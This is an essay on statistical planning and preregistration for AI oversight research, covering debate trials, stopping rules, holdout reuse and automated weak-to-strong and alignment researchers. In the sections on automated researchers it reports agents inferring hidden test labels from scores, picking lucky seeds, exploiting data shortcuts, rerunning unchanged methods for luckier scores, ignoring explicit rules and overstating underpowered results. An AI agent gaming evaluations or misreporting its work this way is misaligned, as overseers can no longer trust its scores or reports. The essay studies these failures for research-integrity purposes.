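If a trial requires an observed gain of 10 points, a protocol with a true gain of 10 points will fail half the time. A team that wants to show a gain of more than 5 points, with 80% power if the true gain is 10, needs about 1,413 verdicts per condition, four times as many as it would need to show a gain above zero.

### Ten verdicts from one judge

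The formula assumes that every verdict is independent. If 35 judges give ten verdicts each, some will be careful throughout and others gullible throughout, so the ten verdicts from one judge tell the team less than ten verdicts from ten judges. The number of verdicts has to grow by the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the number of verdicts per judge, and ρ is the intraclass correlation, which measures how similar one judge's verdicts are in correctness. ρ is 0 if a judge's verdicts are no more alike than verdicts from different judges, and 1 if each judge is either always right or always wrong.

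| Correlation (ρ) | Design effect | Verdicts per condition | Judges per condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 353 | 36 |
| 0.05 | 1.45 | 512 | 52 |
| 0.1 | 1.9 | 671 | 68 |
| 0.2 | 2.8 | 989 | 99 |

Suppose a team collects only 353 verdicts per condition when the correlation is 0.1. If it analyses them as independent, its false-positive rate is over 15% instead of 5%. If it accounts for the correlation, its power is about 53% instead of 80%.

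Carro and colleagues avoided this problem in their human experiments by showing each person only one debate. When people discussed a question in the same room, the researchers treated the room as the unit in their tests. For single AI judges, they measured a correlation of at most 0.04 between verdicts on the same topic. That is weak evidence of how similar ten verdicts from one person would be, so a team should estimate that similarity in a pilot.

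Questions cause the same problem as judges. In Khan and colleagues' main experiment, human judges gave about 20 verdicts per question, so a few unusually easy questions could affect many verdicts. Using the same questions in both conditions helps, because each condition then gets the easy ones. The problem is worst with an AI judge whose randomness is switched off, because asking it about the same debate a thousand times gives hardly more information than asking once.

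### Looking at the results early

If a team tests its results halfway through and stops only if debate is significantly ahead, it is using optional stopping, which gives a useless protocol extra chances to look effective. The table gives the false-positive rates for a team that tests at the 5% level at equally spaced points and stops at the first significant result.

| Looks at the data | False-positive rate | Pocock threshold at each look | Maximum sample |
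|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 168 |
| 2 | 8% | 2.94% | 184 |
| 5 | 14% | 1.58% | 200 |
| 10 | 19% | 1.06% | 220 |

The rates rise more slowly than they would for independent tests, because each look includes the data from earlier ones. But they keep rising, and a team that kept adding data and retesting indefinitely would eventually find a significant result for any protocol.

Medical researchers have known for decades that repeatedly checking a trial's results raises the false-positive rate. Gluud and Thorlund (2025), in *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis*, credit the statistician Klim McPherson with explaining this to doctors in a two-page note. McPherson showed that ten looks raise the rate to nearly 20% and that a significance threshold of 1.07% at each look brings it back to 5%. He also told researchers to fix the number and timing of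 the looks in the trial's protocol.

The simplest remedy is to fix the sample size and analyze the results once, at the end. This suits AI judges, which can give all their verdicts within hours. Human judges are slow and expensive, so a team may want to stop early, and it can do so safely if it uses stricter thresholds.

Pocock's method uses the same strict threshold at every look. A disadvantage is that a trial with ten looks could end with p = 0.03 and still not count as significant. The last column of the table comes from *Sequential methods and trial protocols*, a chapter on clinical trials, and shows how many patients a trial might need in total to detect a difference of half a standard deviation with 90% power.

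O'Brien and Fleming's method makes early stopping very hard and leaves the final test almost unchanged. With five looks, the p-value thresholds are 0.0005%, 0.13%, 0.85%, 2.28% and 4.17%. In the chapter's example with three looks, the maximum sample is 1.6% larger than a fixed trial's, compared with 15% larger for Pocock's method. If the effect is as large as planned, the average sample is 80% of the fixed trial's with O'Brien-Fleming and 72% with Pocock.

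In *Group Sequential Designs Applied in Psychological Research*, Weigl and Ponocny (2020) applied a method between these two to existing survey data on how positively men and women see their lives. A fixed trial would have needed about 170 people, and planning one interim look raised this to 176. After 88 people, the p-value was 0.008, below the threshold of 0.015, so a real trial would have stopped at half the planned size.

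Stopping early for success makes the effect look larger than it is, because trials tend to stop when chance has inflated the estimate. *Sequential methods and trial protocols* reports a simulation with ten looks and a true effect of 0.35 standard deviations, in which the trials that reached significance had an average estimate of 0.53. An oversight team that stops early should therefore correct its observed gain or PGR before quoting it.

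Anytime-valid tests let researchers check the results after every verdict. One such test works like a bet. The team starts with a stake of 1 and pairs each debate verdict with a consultancy verdict on the same question, from different judges each time. The stake grows by 22% if only the debate judge is right, shrinks by 22% if only the consultancy judge is right, and otherwise stays the same.

If debate makes no difference, the bet is fair, and the chance that the stake ever reaches 40 is at most 1 in 40, however long the team continues. The team can therefore claim a gain as soon as the stake reaches 40. With true accuracies of 70% and 60%, this takes roughly 340 pairs on average, about as many as the fixed trial, but an unlucky run can take far longer. The team can stop or continue whenever it likes, provided it chose the size of the bet beforehand.

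### Stopping because success has become unlikely

A team can also stop a trial for futility, when the predicted effect is very unlikely to appear. *Performing high-powered studies efficiently with sequential analyses* lists this as one of three choices at an interim look, along with stopping because the evidence is convincing and collecting more data.

If debate and consultancy are level halfway through the trial with 353 independent verdicts per condition, debate would need to lead by 14 points in the second half to finish 7 points ahead. The chance of that is only about 21%, even if debate's true gain is 10 points. Stopping whenever debate is level or behind at the halfway point would end half of all trials in which debate has no true gain, but only about 2% of trials in which its true gain is 10 points.

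Stopping for futility doesn't increase the risk of a false success, because it only removes chances to succeed. But it doesn't always show that the protocol failed. If debate is level at the halfway point, the 95% interval still runs from about −10 to 10. The plan should state whether such a stop counts as failure or as no verdict, so that a team can't choose whichever reading fits its opinion of the protocol.

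### A complete commitment for one trial

This invented plan puts these pieces together. Judges accept or reject a proposed answer. One AI system defends the answer, and in the debate condition another attacks it. The team expects judges to be 60% accurate after consultancy and 70% accurate after debate, and a pilot suggests a correlation of 0.1 between verdicts from the same judge.

| Part | Commitment |
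|---|---|
| Sample | 680 proposed answers, half of them wrong, each judged once in each condition. Each condition has 68 judges, who give ten verdicts each, on five right and five wrong answers. Nobody judges in both conditions |
| Primary outcome | Accuracy after debate minus accuracy after consultancy, with an interval that allows for the correlation between one judge's verdicts |
| Smallest gain worth acting on | 10 points |
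| Validity condition | In a separate test with other judges, a consultant gets them to accept at least 40 of 100 wrong answers. If not, the trial is void and the main part does not start |
| Exclusions | The team replaces anyone who fails a comprehension test, which all judges take before their first verdict |
| Interim look | After 34 judges per condition, with a 99.5% interval. If the whole interval lies below 10 points, the team stops and reports failure. It does not stop early for success |
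| End | After 68 judges per condition, with a 95.2% interval. The team does not add more judges |
| Success | The whole interval lies above 0 and reaches at least 10 points, and the 95% upper bound on the false acceptance rate after debate is below 35% |
| Failure | The whole interval lies below 10 points, or the 95% lower bound on the false acceptance rate after debate is above 35% |
| No verdict | Any other result |

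The two interval widths correspond to the O'Brien-Fleming thresholds for two looks, 0.5% and 4.8%. The extra look raises the required sample by less than 1%, and rounding up to 68 judges covers the increase. PANDA's *Group Sequential Design (GSD)*, part of an online guide to trial methods, describes a similar design in a Covid-19 drug trial, with one O'Brien-Fleming look planned for the first 150 patients. The team won't stop early for success, because it wants all 340 wrong answers for the false acceptance rate and because stopping early could exaggerate the gain.

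The 35% cap would be far too loose for a protocol that anyone relied on, but a stricter cap would make little sense for judges who are expected to be wrong 30% of the time. After allowing for the correlation, debate meets the cap if judges accept at most 102 of the 340 wrong answers, and fails it if they accept 137 or more.

If the correlation is as expected, debate passes the accuracy test if it finishes at least about 7 points ahead and fails if it finishes less than about 3 points ahead. With a true gain of 10 points, it passes about 80% of the time and fails about 2% of the time. With no true gain, these chances are reversed. With a true gain of 5 points, it passes about 29% of the time and fails about 29% of the time, and the result is otherwise inconclusive. A team that would care about a gain of 5 points needs a larger trial.

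### Three results under the same rule

**Debate finishes 9 points ahead.** Judges give 483 correct verdicts after debate (71.0%) and 422 after consultancy (62.1%). The interval for the difference runs from about 2 to 16 points. After debate, judges accept 88 of the 340 wrong answers (26%), which meets the cap. The trial is a success, and the team can say that debate beats consultancy, but not that it adds at least 9 points, since the true gain may be as small as 2.

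More gullible judges could also have reached the same accuracy. If they had accepted 120 wrong answers and rejected fewer right ones, the false acceptance rate would have been 35%, too high for success and too low for failure. The trial would have ended without a verdict, even though debate's lead in accuracy was significant.

**Debate finishes 5 points ahead.** Judges give 449 correct verdicts after debate (66.0%) and 415 after consultancy (61.0%). The interval for the difference runs from about −2 to 12 points, so the trial is inconclusive unless the false acceptance rate makes it a failure. Under the plan, the team has to publish the result as it stands, even if it is tempted to call this a promising trend and recruit another 20 judges per condition. It can then start a new trial, with its own sample size, and report both.

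**Debate is 5 points behind at the interim look.** After 340 verdicts per condition, judges are right 197 times after debate (57.9%) and 214 times after consultancy (62.9%). The 99.5% interval for the difference runs from about −19 to 9 points. Because the interval excludes a gain of 10, the team stops and reports failure, having used half of the planned verdicts. The team can't claim that debate makes judges worse, since the interval includes 0. It also can't now call the consultants too weak for a fair comparison, because it checked their persuasiveness before the trial began.

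## How often may researchers consult the answers while improving a method?

A stopping rule and a success threshold protect a single trial, but before that trial a team has usually spent months improving its protocol and scoring each version against known answers. Every score reveals a little about those answers, so a team that acts on enough scores will fit its method to the test questions, even if nobody on the team ever sees an answer.

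### The luckiest of many equal models

Suppose a team trains many copies of a student model that differ only in their random seed, which sets random details such as the order of the training examples. Each copy would answer 70% of questions correctly in the long run, but on a 400-question test its score typically differs from 70% by about 2.3 percentage points by chance. The team keeps the copy with the highest score.

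| Copies scored | Expected best score | PGR with a floor of 60% and a ceiling of 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.0% | 0.50 |
| 10 | 73.5% | 0.68 |
| 100 | 75.7% | 0.79 |
| 1,000 | 77.4% | 0.87 |

On new questions, the winner would fall back to about 70%. The table assumes that the copies make independent mistakes. Real copies make many of the same mistakes, so the inflation would be smaller. A larger test would also reduce it. With 10,000 questions, the best of 100 copies would gain about one percentage point.

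The problem gets worse when each version builds on earlier scores. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, simulated an analyst working with pure noise. The labels were coin flips, so no classifier's true accuracy could exceed 50%. The analyst looked for attributes that correlated with the labels in the training data, kept those that also correlated with them in a held-out set of 10,000 examples, and combined 500 of them. The resulting classifier scored over 63% on the held-out set. The analyst had already used that set to choose the attributes, so it could no longer serve as an independent final test, even though checking each attribute against held-out data looks like good practice.

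### Rationing the feedback

Organisers of machine-learning competitions have the same problem, because entrants submit predictions repeatedly and see their scores on a public leaderboard. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) reports that the worst-case error of an ordinary leaderboard grows with the square root of the number of submissions, so a hundred times as many submissions can make the error ten times as large. The paper proposes releasing a new score only when a submission clearly beats the entrant's previous best, so that entrants can't exploit small fluctuations.

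Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, went further with AI agents that developed machine-learning models. After each submission, the agent learned only whether it had beaten its own best result. The researchers fixed a budget in advance of 50 submissions and at most seven improvements. Under those limits, the agent can reach its seventh improvement through about 14 million different sequences of yes and no. The final model depends on the test answers only through that sequence, so the researchers can correct for all the models that the agent might have ended up with:

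margin = √( ln(2N / δ) / 2n )

Here N is the number of possible sequences, n is the number of test questions, and δ is the accepted chance of error (0.05 divided by 7, because the guarantee covers all seven improvements). With 5,000 questions, the measured accuracy is within 4.7 points of the true accuracy. With 400 questions, the same formula gives a margin of about 17 points, which would be most of the gap between floor and ceiling in a typical oversight experiment.

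These are worst cases, and in practice reuse often does much less damage. On all eight datasets that Bertran and colleagues tried, agents that saw only scores did not overfit, even in runs with hundreds of attempts. Agents with yes-or-no feedback did as well as those that saw full scores, or slightly better. The paper also cites a comparison of public and final rankings in over a hundred Kaggle competitions, which found little sign of substantial overfitting. The agents did overfit when the researchers gave them the validation data itself and told them to maximise the score above all else. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, their validation score was more than 10% better than their score on data they had not seen.

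Unreliable scoring can also look like overfitting. *AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026) ran research agents on Kaggle competitions for up to three days. Agents that scored their own work reached the 57th percentile of human entrants after one day and were at the 56th after three. When an outside program scored every attempt on the same hidden examples, they reached the 72nd and then the 76th. Choosing the final entry on a separate hidden set made little further difference, so the researchers blame the earlier stall on lucky data splits and scoring bugs. They add that true overfitting could still become a problem as agents get more computing power.

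This offers oversight researchers only limited reassurance. Bertran and colleagues had at least 5,000 validation examples per task and told their agents to try a range of approaches and choose among them by the metric. An oversight team may have a few hundred questions, a PGR that magnifies small differences, and agents whose only task is to raise it.

### Nine agents with unlimited scoring

In April 2026, Anthropic published an experiment of this kind, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*. Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents the problem of training a strong model (4 billion parameters) on labels from a weak one (0.5 billion). The models' main task was to predict which of two chat replies people prefer.

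Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four existing methods, and their best PGR was 0.23. The agents then worked for five days, a combined 800 hours, at a cost of about $18,000, and their best method reached a PGR of 0.97. The agents proposed ideas, trained models, and shared findings and code. The researchers removed the test labels from the agents' workspaces, but the agents could submit predictions to a scoring service as often as they liked and received a PGR each time.

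The rise from 0.23 to 0.97 reflects both better ideas and far more attempts. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that, with unlimited scoring, their test set was "essentially" a validation set, so they tried the agents' methods elsewhere. Anthropic's shorter account, *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), gives the PGRs for two methods on maths and coding tasks, where the model had to judge whether an answer or a program was correct. The last column applies the thresholds from the invented debate trial, 0.5 for success and 0.2 for failure.

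| Method | Test | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best on chat | Chat, scored throughout development | PGR 0.97 | Not a confirmatory test |
| Best on chat | Maths | PGR 0.94 | Success |
| Best on chat | Coding | PGR 0.47 | Inconclusive |
| Runner-up on chat | Maths | PGR 0.75 | Success |
| Runner-up on chat | Coding | Below 0 | Failure |
| Another leading method (PGR 0.78 on chat) | Claude Sonnet 4, chat helpfulness | +0.5 points, within noise | No threshold in points to apply |

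The runner-up relied heavily on what the strong model could already do without training, and the strong model was much worse at coding than at maths.

Researchers who set a threshold in advance should also specify which tests it applies to, and those tests should match the claim. If the claim is that agents can find methods that work on new tasks, the primary outcome could be the PGR of the method with the highest chat score, measured separately on maths and coding. The result would be inconclusive if the plan required 0.5 on both, but a success if it required only an average of 0.5, since the average is about 0.7. The plan would also have to limit retuning, because the researchers allowed new settings for each dataset, though no changes to the method itself.

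If the claim is that the methods help with production models, the threshold should apply to the trial on Claude Sonnet 4 and be stated in points on a named evaluation. The gain of 0.5 points came from the best configuration the team tried, so even that figure may be too high. Wen and colleagues suspect that they elicited the model's preferences poorly, which left too weak a signal for correcting the labels. They may be right, but a team can measure that signal before training anything, so its strength would have made a good validity condition.

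The production trial also tested a different method from the one that scored 0.97. According to Anthropic's summary, the team tried the agents' "most effective method", but the method described in the full report combines the weak labels with the strong model's own estimates and had a PGR of 0.78 on the chat task. A reader who sees 0.97 followed by a null result could wrongly conclude that the same method failed at scale. If the plan had included a rule for choosing the method, such as taking the one with the highest chat score, both results would have been for the same method.

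### What the agents did with the scores

Some agents tried many random seeds, kept the model that happened to score best and used it to train the next generation. Others used the scores they got back to work out some of the hidden test labels. Agents also found shortcuts in the data. On maths, the most common answer to a problem was usually right, so an agent could ignore the weak supervisor. On coding, agents ran the programs to see whether they worked.

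The researchers had not predicted these tricks, and when they patched the environment, the agents found new ones. Anthropic reports that it detected and disqualified such entries. The PGR of 0.94 on maths, for a method developed on chat, is also good evidence that much of the improvement was real. Still, it is impossible to say how much of the 0.97 was due to luck with the test questions.

Wen and colleagues found that limiting submissions worked only when the limit was very strict, such as about ten submissions across hundreds of hours of work. With any limit they considered practical, the agents rationed their submissions and used the same tricks. A limit reduces the number of scores but not the information in each one. Yes-or-no feedback would slow an agent down in working out the labels, but the agent could still use it to pick a lucky seed.

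Testing on a different kind of question did not reliably expose the gaming either. The out-of-distribution tests used competition problems from another source for maths and harder problems for coding. Methods that exploited patterns in the data often did well on these too. This makes sense if the new questions contain the same shortcut. For example, the most common answer to a harder maths problem can also be the right one.

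A team can look for some of these shortcuts by replacing the weak supervisor's labels with random ones and rerunning the method. If the PGR barely changes, the supervisor's labels weren't responsible for the improvement. The method may still have drawn out knowledge the strong model already had, which would be useful, but the team could not present the result as evidence that weak supervision works.

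### Ten alignment failures

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026), a follow-up, had stricter rules. The researchers asked agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small models, including deception, sycophancy and compliance with jailbreaks. Five agents worked on each behaviour in parallel for up to 48 hours. They could see their scores on three to five benchmarks but not the test examples.

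The score resembles a PGR, with the untrained model as the floor and a perfect result as the ceiling. The researchers combined the benchmarks with a geometric mean, which is zero if any benchmark fails to improve. Anthropic reports that the agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure.

A separate benchmark stayed hidden from the agents, and the top method for each failure beat the untrained model on it in all ten cases. Chen and colleagues then used the hidden benchmark to choose among the leading methods, and tested their choices with Petri, a tool in which one AI model invents scenarios and questions the target over several turns while a judge model rates the target's behaviour. They say that this choice turned the hidden benchmark into a validation set and that Petri was the real test. The chosen methods did better than the untrained model in almost every comparison,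 including on models up to 4.7 times larger.

The capability rule was loose. It rejected a method only if the trained model's 95% interval on any of three capability benchmarks lay entirely below the untrained model's interval. With 200 to 300 questions per benchmark, a model could lose roughly 11 to 13 points and still pass. The selected methods scored lower on following instructions in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. Chen and colleagues accept that the rule only excludes a collapse in capability. A non-inferiority test with a margin of 3 points would have been much stricter, but at an accuracy of 60% it would have needed about 4,200 independent answers per model for 80% power.

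| Criterion | Fixed before the results? |
|---|---|
| The score to raise | Yes, the geometric mean over named benchmarks |
| Unacceptable loss of capability | Yes, but only large losses on three benchmarks |
| Description of each method | Yes, agents wrote it before training and could not edit it afterwards |
| Test that plays no part in choosing a method | Yes, the Petri audits |
| Share of the gap that counts as success | No threshold given |
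| Improvement in the audits that counts as success | No threshold given |

The frozen descriptions stop an agent from inventing a rationale after seeing its score. But they deliberately omit any predicted result, so they commit the agent to a method but don't specify what result would count against it. There is also no success threshold, so readers have to decide for themselves whether closing 26% of a gap is a modest success or a failure.

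Another experiment shows how much a rejection rule can change the main result. Agents spent a week reducing ten failures at once in a model with 32 billion parameters. The researchers had decided beforehand to reject any version that refused harmless requests measurably more often than the original. The highest-scoring version reached 48.0 on their 100-point scale but broke this rule, and the best version that passed scored 21.6. If the researchers had seen the 48.0 before deciding how much extra refusal to allow, they would have had a strong reason to be lenient.

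### How much of the climb was real?

The follow-up also provides direct evidence about repeated scoring. Each reported method was the best of roughly 150, and Chen and colleagues note that this biases its score upwards. They also asked 28 human safety researchers for ideas, and the best agent method beat the best human idea on all seven failures the humans worked on. But the humans submitted their ideas without seeing any scores, so the comparison is partly between roughly 150 attempts and one. Chen and colleagues do not treat it as a direct contest.

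For two failures, they ran Petri audits on methods from different parts of the ranking. Lower scores mean safer behaviour. On deception, a method near the bottom scored 8.1, one near the middle 5.4 and the winner 5.7. On prompt injection, the corresponding scores were 7.8, 2.5 and 2.1. The methods near the middle therefore achieved nearly all of the improvement that the audits could detect. This evidence is suggestive at best, because they audited only four methods per failure. The top methods may have fitted the benchmarks more closely, or the small models may have had little room left to improve.

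Gains from optimising against a single benchmark may not carry over to others. A team of agents that saw scores from only one prompt-injection benchmark developed a method that closed 70.9% of the gap on it. On two other benchmarks, the same method closed 2.0% of the gap and widened it by 11.9%, respectively. A held-out set drawn from the first benchmark would probably not have revealed this, because the method really had improved on that kind of question.

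A monitor found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score, which is a form of optional stopping. One agent described it as "a lottery on a fixed-quality model". This was the only kind of cheating that worked, and one such rerun reached the top three of its ranking. Researchers can prevent this by fixing the number of runs per method and averaging all of them.

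An audit stops being an independent test once agents optimise for it. Chen and colleagues also had Claude Sonnet 5 improve an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, scoring the attempts with Petri itself. After more than 50 attempts, the best version closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the released model. The 65% is a development score, like the 0.97 in the earlier experiment, so the result should be checked with a test that the agent was not trying to pass.

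### Sealed tasks and one final run

Researchers can consult the answers to development tasks as often as they like, provided that they keep other tasks for the final test. An invented plan for a team of agents working on weak-to-strong training could read:

Agents may score their methods on the development tasks without limit. On a separate set of selection tasks, they get 50 submissions and learn only whether each one beat the best so far. A service that the agents cannot edit logs every submission, including reruns and failures. A colleague outside the team keeps a sealed set of tasks from datasets that nobody used during development. When development ends, the team hands over one method with its code, settings and thresholds. The colleague trains it once with each of five seeds chosen beforehand, reports the average, and publishes the result with the number of submissions in the log.

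The sealed tasks should differ from the development tasks in source and subject as well as in their questions, because Wen and colleagues' agents found shortcuts that still worked when the questions changed. For the same reason, it is worth copying Burns and colleagues, who held out their largest model as well as some tasks. The logged number of submissions lets readers judge how hard the team searched. A PGR of 0.6 after five submissions is better evidence than the same score on the same tasks after 500.

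The service has to enforce these limits because instructions may not be enough. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents six days to answer the research questions of two unpublished papers. The agents ignored explicit rules about how long to explore, how often to seek reviews and how long the paper could be. They also presented negative results from underpowered experiments as real findings.

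Reading the agents' work can't replace the final run either. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that when agents learn to produce research that people approve of, the remaining errors will tend to be those that reviewers are least likely to notice. Rerunning the method on sealed tasks can show that it doesn't work, even if nobody has found the error. The rerun can only reveal errors that affect the score, so a badly chosen measure would still mislead everyone.

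Sealing is harder when the experiment consists of prompting a public model. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) points out that preregistration works because the data do not exist yet, but anyone can run a released model before writing the plan. As the title suggests, a team can commit to using a model that has not been released yet. A debate team could name a particular company's next release as its judge. The team would need a validity condition for the capability gap between judge and debaters, since the new model might be strong enough to judge without their help.

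If the method fails the final test, the team can study the results and improve it, but the sealed tasks then become development tasks. The next attempt needs new sealed tasks, and the log has to include the failed test.

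## Does committing in advance improve research, and what does it cost?

Most of the evidence on advance commitment comes from medicine and psychology. Researchers who register a plan often report fewer positive results, as one would expect if registration stops them from picking the best-looking outcome. But researchers were not randomly assigned to register their plans in any of the comparisons below, so other differences could explain part of the gap.

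### Fewer positive results, for several possible reasons

Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, examined 55 large heart-disease trials funded by a US government institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the primary outcome. Of the 25 published later, only 2 (8%) did. Investigators had registered all of the later trials before publication and none of the earlier ones.

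Twelve of the 25 registered trials found a significant benefit on some cardiovascular measure other than the primary outcome. If the investigators had been free to choose their outcome at the end, about half could have reported a success, close to the earlier 57%.

Other things changed around 2000 too. Ordinary heart care had improved, which made it harder for a new treatment to add anything, and the institute had become directly involved in most of the trials. Registration also can't have shaped the original design of 18 of the 25 later trials, because their funding began before the registry opened in 2000, though it could still stop their investigators from switching outcomes at the end.

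Researchers have made similar comparisons in psychology and brain research. *An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) compared 152 ordinary psychology papers with 71 registered reports, for which a journal reviews the plan and decides whether to publish the study before anyone knows the results. *The Meaningfulness of Effect Sizes in Psychological Research* (Schäfer and Schwarz, 2019) compared the size of published effects in studies with and without preregistration. *Brain Association Studies in 2024* covers 515 studies, 26 of them preregistered, that looked for links between the brain and psychological traits. *Preregistration in practice* (van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues, 2023) matched 193 preregistered psychology studies with 193 that were not preregistered.

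| Comparison | Measure | Without advance commitment | With it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheel and colleagues | Papers whose first hypothesis found support | 96% | 44% |
| Schäfer and Schwarz | Median effect, as a correlation | 0.36 | 0.16 |
| *Brain Association Studies in 2024* | Studies with at least one significant result | 97% | 81% |
| van den Akker and colleagues | Average share of positive results per study | 68% | 69% |

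The first comparison has the largest gap, but it combines two effects. Researchers who use a registered report commit to a plan, and they also know that the journal will publish a null result. With ordinary preregistration, a journal can still reject a null result, or the researchers may never submit it. Some teams may also choose registered reports for claims they already doubt.

Van den Akker and colleagues left out registered reports and matched each preregistered study with a paper from the same year that cited much of the same literature. Preregistered studies had somewhat smaller effects on average (0.29 against 0.36), but the difference was not significant. The share of positive results was almost the same in both groups. But the groups may not be fully comparable, because the researchers counted only results that matched a registered hypothesis in the preregistered studies. The other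 papers had no registered hypotheses, so the researchers counted nearly every test in the results section.

The two groups did differ clearly in planning. Of the preregistered studies, 55% based their sample size on a power analysis, compared with 23% of the others, and the median sample was 216 instead of 116. The paper also cites an earlier comparison by Toth and colleagues, in which 43% of preregistered studies had a stopping rule, compared with 2% of the others. People who choose to preregister may already be more careful, so this doesn't prove that registration made them plan better.

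Summaries of this literature can be more favourable to preregistration than the studies they cite. The matched comparison by van den Akker and colleagues did not establish that preregistered studies tend to report smaller effects or more null results, though Vaccaro cites it, among other sources, for both claims.

### Plans that researchers did not follow

One reason for the mixed results may be that many researchers depart from their plans without saying so. In *Comparing dream to reality*, Claesen, Gomes and colleagues (2021) checked articles that had earned a preregistration badge from the journal *Psychological Science* between 2015 and 2017. They found 38 plans but excluded 11, either because they couldn't tell which document was the final plan or because the plan lacked basic details, usually the statistical analysis.

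Of the remaining 27 studies, two followed their plan completely and one disclosed every deviation. The other 24 had at least one deviation that the article didn't fully disclose, most often in the statistical analysis (13 studies) or the rules for excluding data (12 studies).

Medicine has the same problem despite its longer experience with registration. *Discrepancy review* cites meta-analyses of more than 6,000 publications, which estimate that about a third of registered studies have a discrepancy in a primary outcome. In *COMPare*, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) wrote correction letters about 58 misreported trials in leading medical journals. According to *Influence of peer review on the reporting of primary outcome(s)*, the 67 trials they had checked left out 354 planned outcomes and added 357 new ones without disclosure.

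These failures came to light because the plans were available and somebody compared the papers with them. The journals' reviewers had evidently missed some.

Many deviations are harmless or even improve the study. One team in Claesen and colleagues' sample planned to test 80 children and tested 81 by mistake. Another excluded eight participants under its registered rule and four more who had clearly not followed the instructions. It reported that the four extra exclusions were unplanned and that including those people didn't change the results. Van den Akker and colleagues changed their own plan by dropping some hypotheses from one analysis because including them made the comparison less fair, and they also reported the result both ways (p = 0.96 and p = 0.98).

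FORRT, an organisation that promotes open research methods, advises researchers to explain how each change to their plan affected the results. In an oversight trial, the list of changes should also record which results the team had seen when it made each one. For example, replacing a judge model is unremarkable before anyone has scored a debate, but suspicious once the team knows that the debate method is losing.

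### Three studies of AI judges

Machine learning researchers have little experience with preregistration. Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams (2025) report in *Reproducibility* that NeurIPS, one of the field's main conferences, hosted preregistration workshops in 2020 and 2021. These attracted few submissions compared with the main conference, and AI research venues do not require preregistration. In oversight research, Recchia and colleagues preregistered the chat experiment described earlier, so readers can see which of their predictions failed.

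In 2026, researchers in three studies of AI judges kept their own records of what they had committed to. None of the studies tested a full oversight protocol, but many oversight experiments use a judge model as the supervisor, and the same kinds of record would work there.

Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, tested whether five AI judges give better scores after another model rewrites the parts of their instructions on which they disagree. The plan had nine primary comparisons across three datasets. Agreement among the judges was measured on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A rise counted as an effect only if it was at least 0.05 and its 95% interval excluded zero.

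On news summaries, agreement among the judges rose by 0.069, but their agreement with human experts did not detectably change. On a set of dialogues, agreement among the judges rose by 0.027, with an interval just above zero. Researchers without a threshold could have presented this as a second success, but it did not count as one under the plan, and it was not statistically significant after correction for nine tests.

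Han and Kim saved their plan under a version-control tag, which labels one state of a project's files, before the judges scored any evaluation data. They then sealed the final settings with a cryptographic hash. An appendix lists later changes by date, including a replaced judge model and a preliminary check relaxed after one judge failed it. They call this procedure "a self-registration".

In *Trainable Boundary-Keeping Where No Formal Answer Exists*, Yin (2026) trained a model to refuse to act on claims that the evidence doesn't support. Correct refusals rose from 25% to 100% in a sample of 40 answers per model. Yin had frozen a set of predictions on 1 September 2026, and a table in the paper separates them from measures added over the following week and from interpretations made after the results.

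This table matters because the headline result comes from one of the added measures. When the prompt asked whether a claim held up, the untrained model already refused correctly 75% to 85% of the time, which left little room for improvement. Yin therefore relied on a version that told the model to act on the claim without inviting it to evaluate anything. This was sensible, but it changed the outcome measure, and a reader who saw only the word "pre-registered" in the abstract would not know that.

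*The Judge Knows When It Knows* (Dooskin, 2026) describes tests by the company Squoosh of its own product. Squoosh wanted to know whether a model could predict from screenshots which of two versions of a web page had done better in a real experiment with visitors. A ledger of 18 dated entries lists the tests and their verdicts, most of them negative.

The model seemed to do better when all the votes in its panel agreed, which was one of the more promising results. In earlier data, these unanimous calls had a Cohen's kappa of about 0.35, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. On 109 held-out tests, the panel was unanimous 33 times, and kappa for those calls was −0.10.

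The model was right on 76% of those 33 calls, but always choosing the newer version of the page would have been right 94% of the time. The company had made kappa the deciding measure before the test, so it couldn't switch afterwards to accuracy, which would have made the model look good.

The rule still favored the company. It required about 140 unanimous calls before a result could count as confirmed. With fewer calls, a good result could count as encouraging but a bad one could only count as inconclusive, so the held-out test could not fail. Dooskin discloses this and has registered a larger test with data from a partner company.

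### What each record proves to an outsider

| Record | What an outsider can learn | What the outsider has to take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Tag and hash (Han and Kim) | Whether the released settings match the published hash | That the hash existed before the results |
| Table of frozen and added predictions (Yin) | Which results the author says came from the original plan | The dates and the wording of the frozen plan |
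| Dated ledger (Dooskin) | How many attempts lie behind the claims that survived | The dates, and that the ledger is complete |
| Public registry | That this plan existed on this date | That nobody had already run the experiment |

A hash is a short code that a program calculates from a file. Changing the file changes the hash, so a team can prove that its plan existed on a certain day by giving the hash to an outsider that day. If the hash first appears in the finished paper, the team could have written the file after seeing the results. Dates in a repository don't prove when the plan was written either, because the repository's owner can usually change them.

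Han and Kim's paper also prints only the first 8 of the hash's 64 characters. A computer could find an altered file with the same 8 characters after roughly four billion attempts, which would take minutes. There is no sign that they did this, but a reader can't rule it out from the paper alone.

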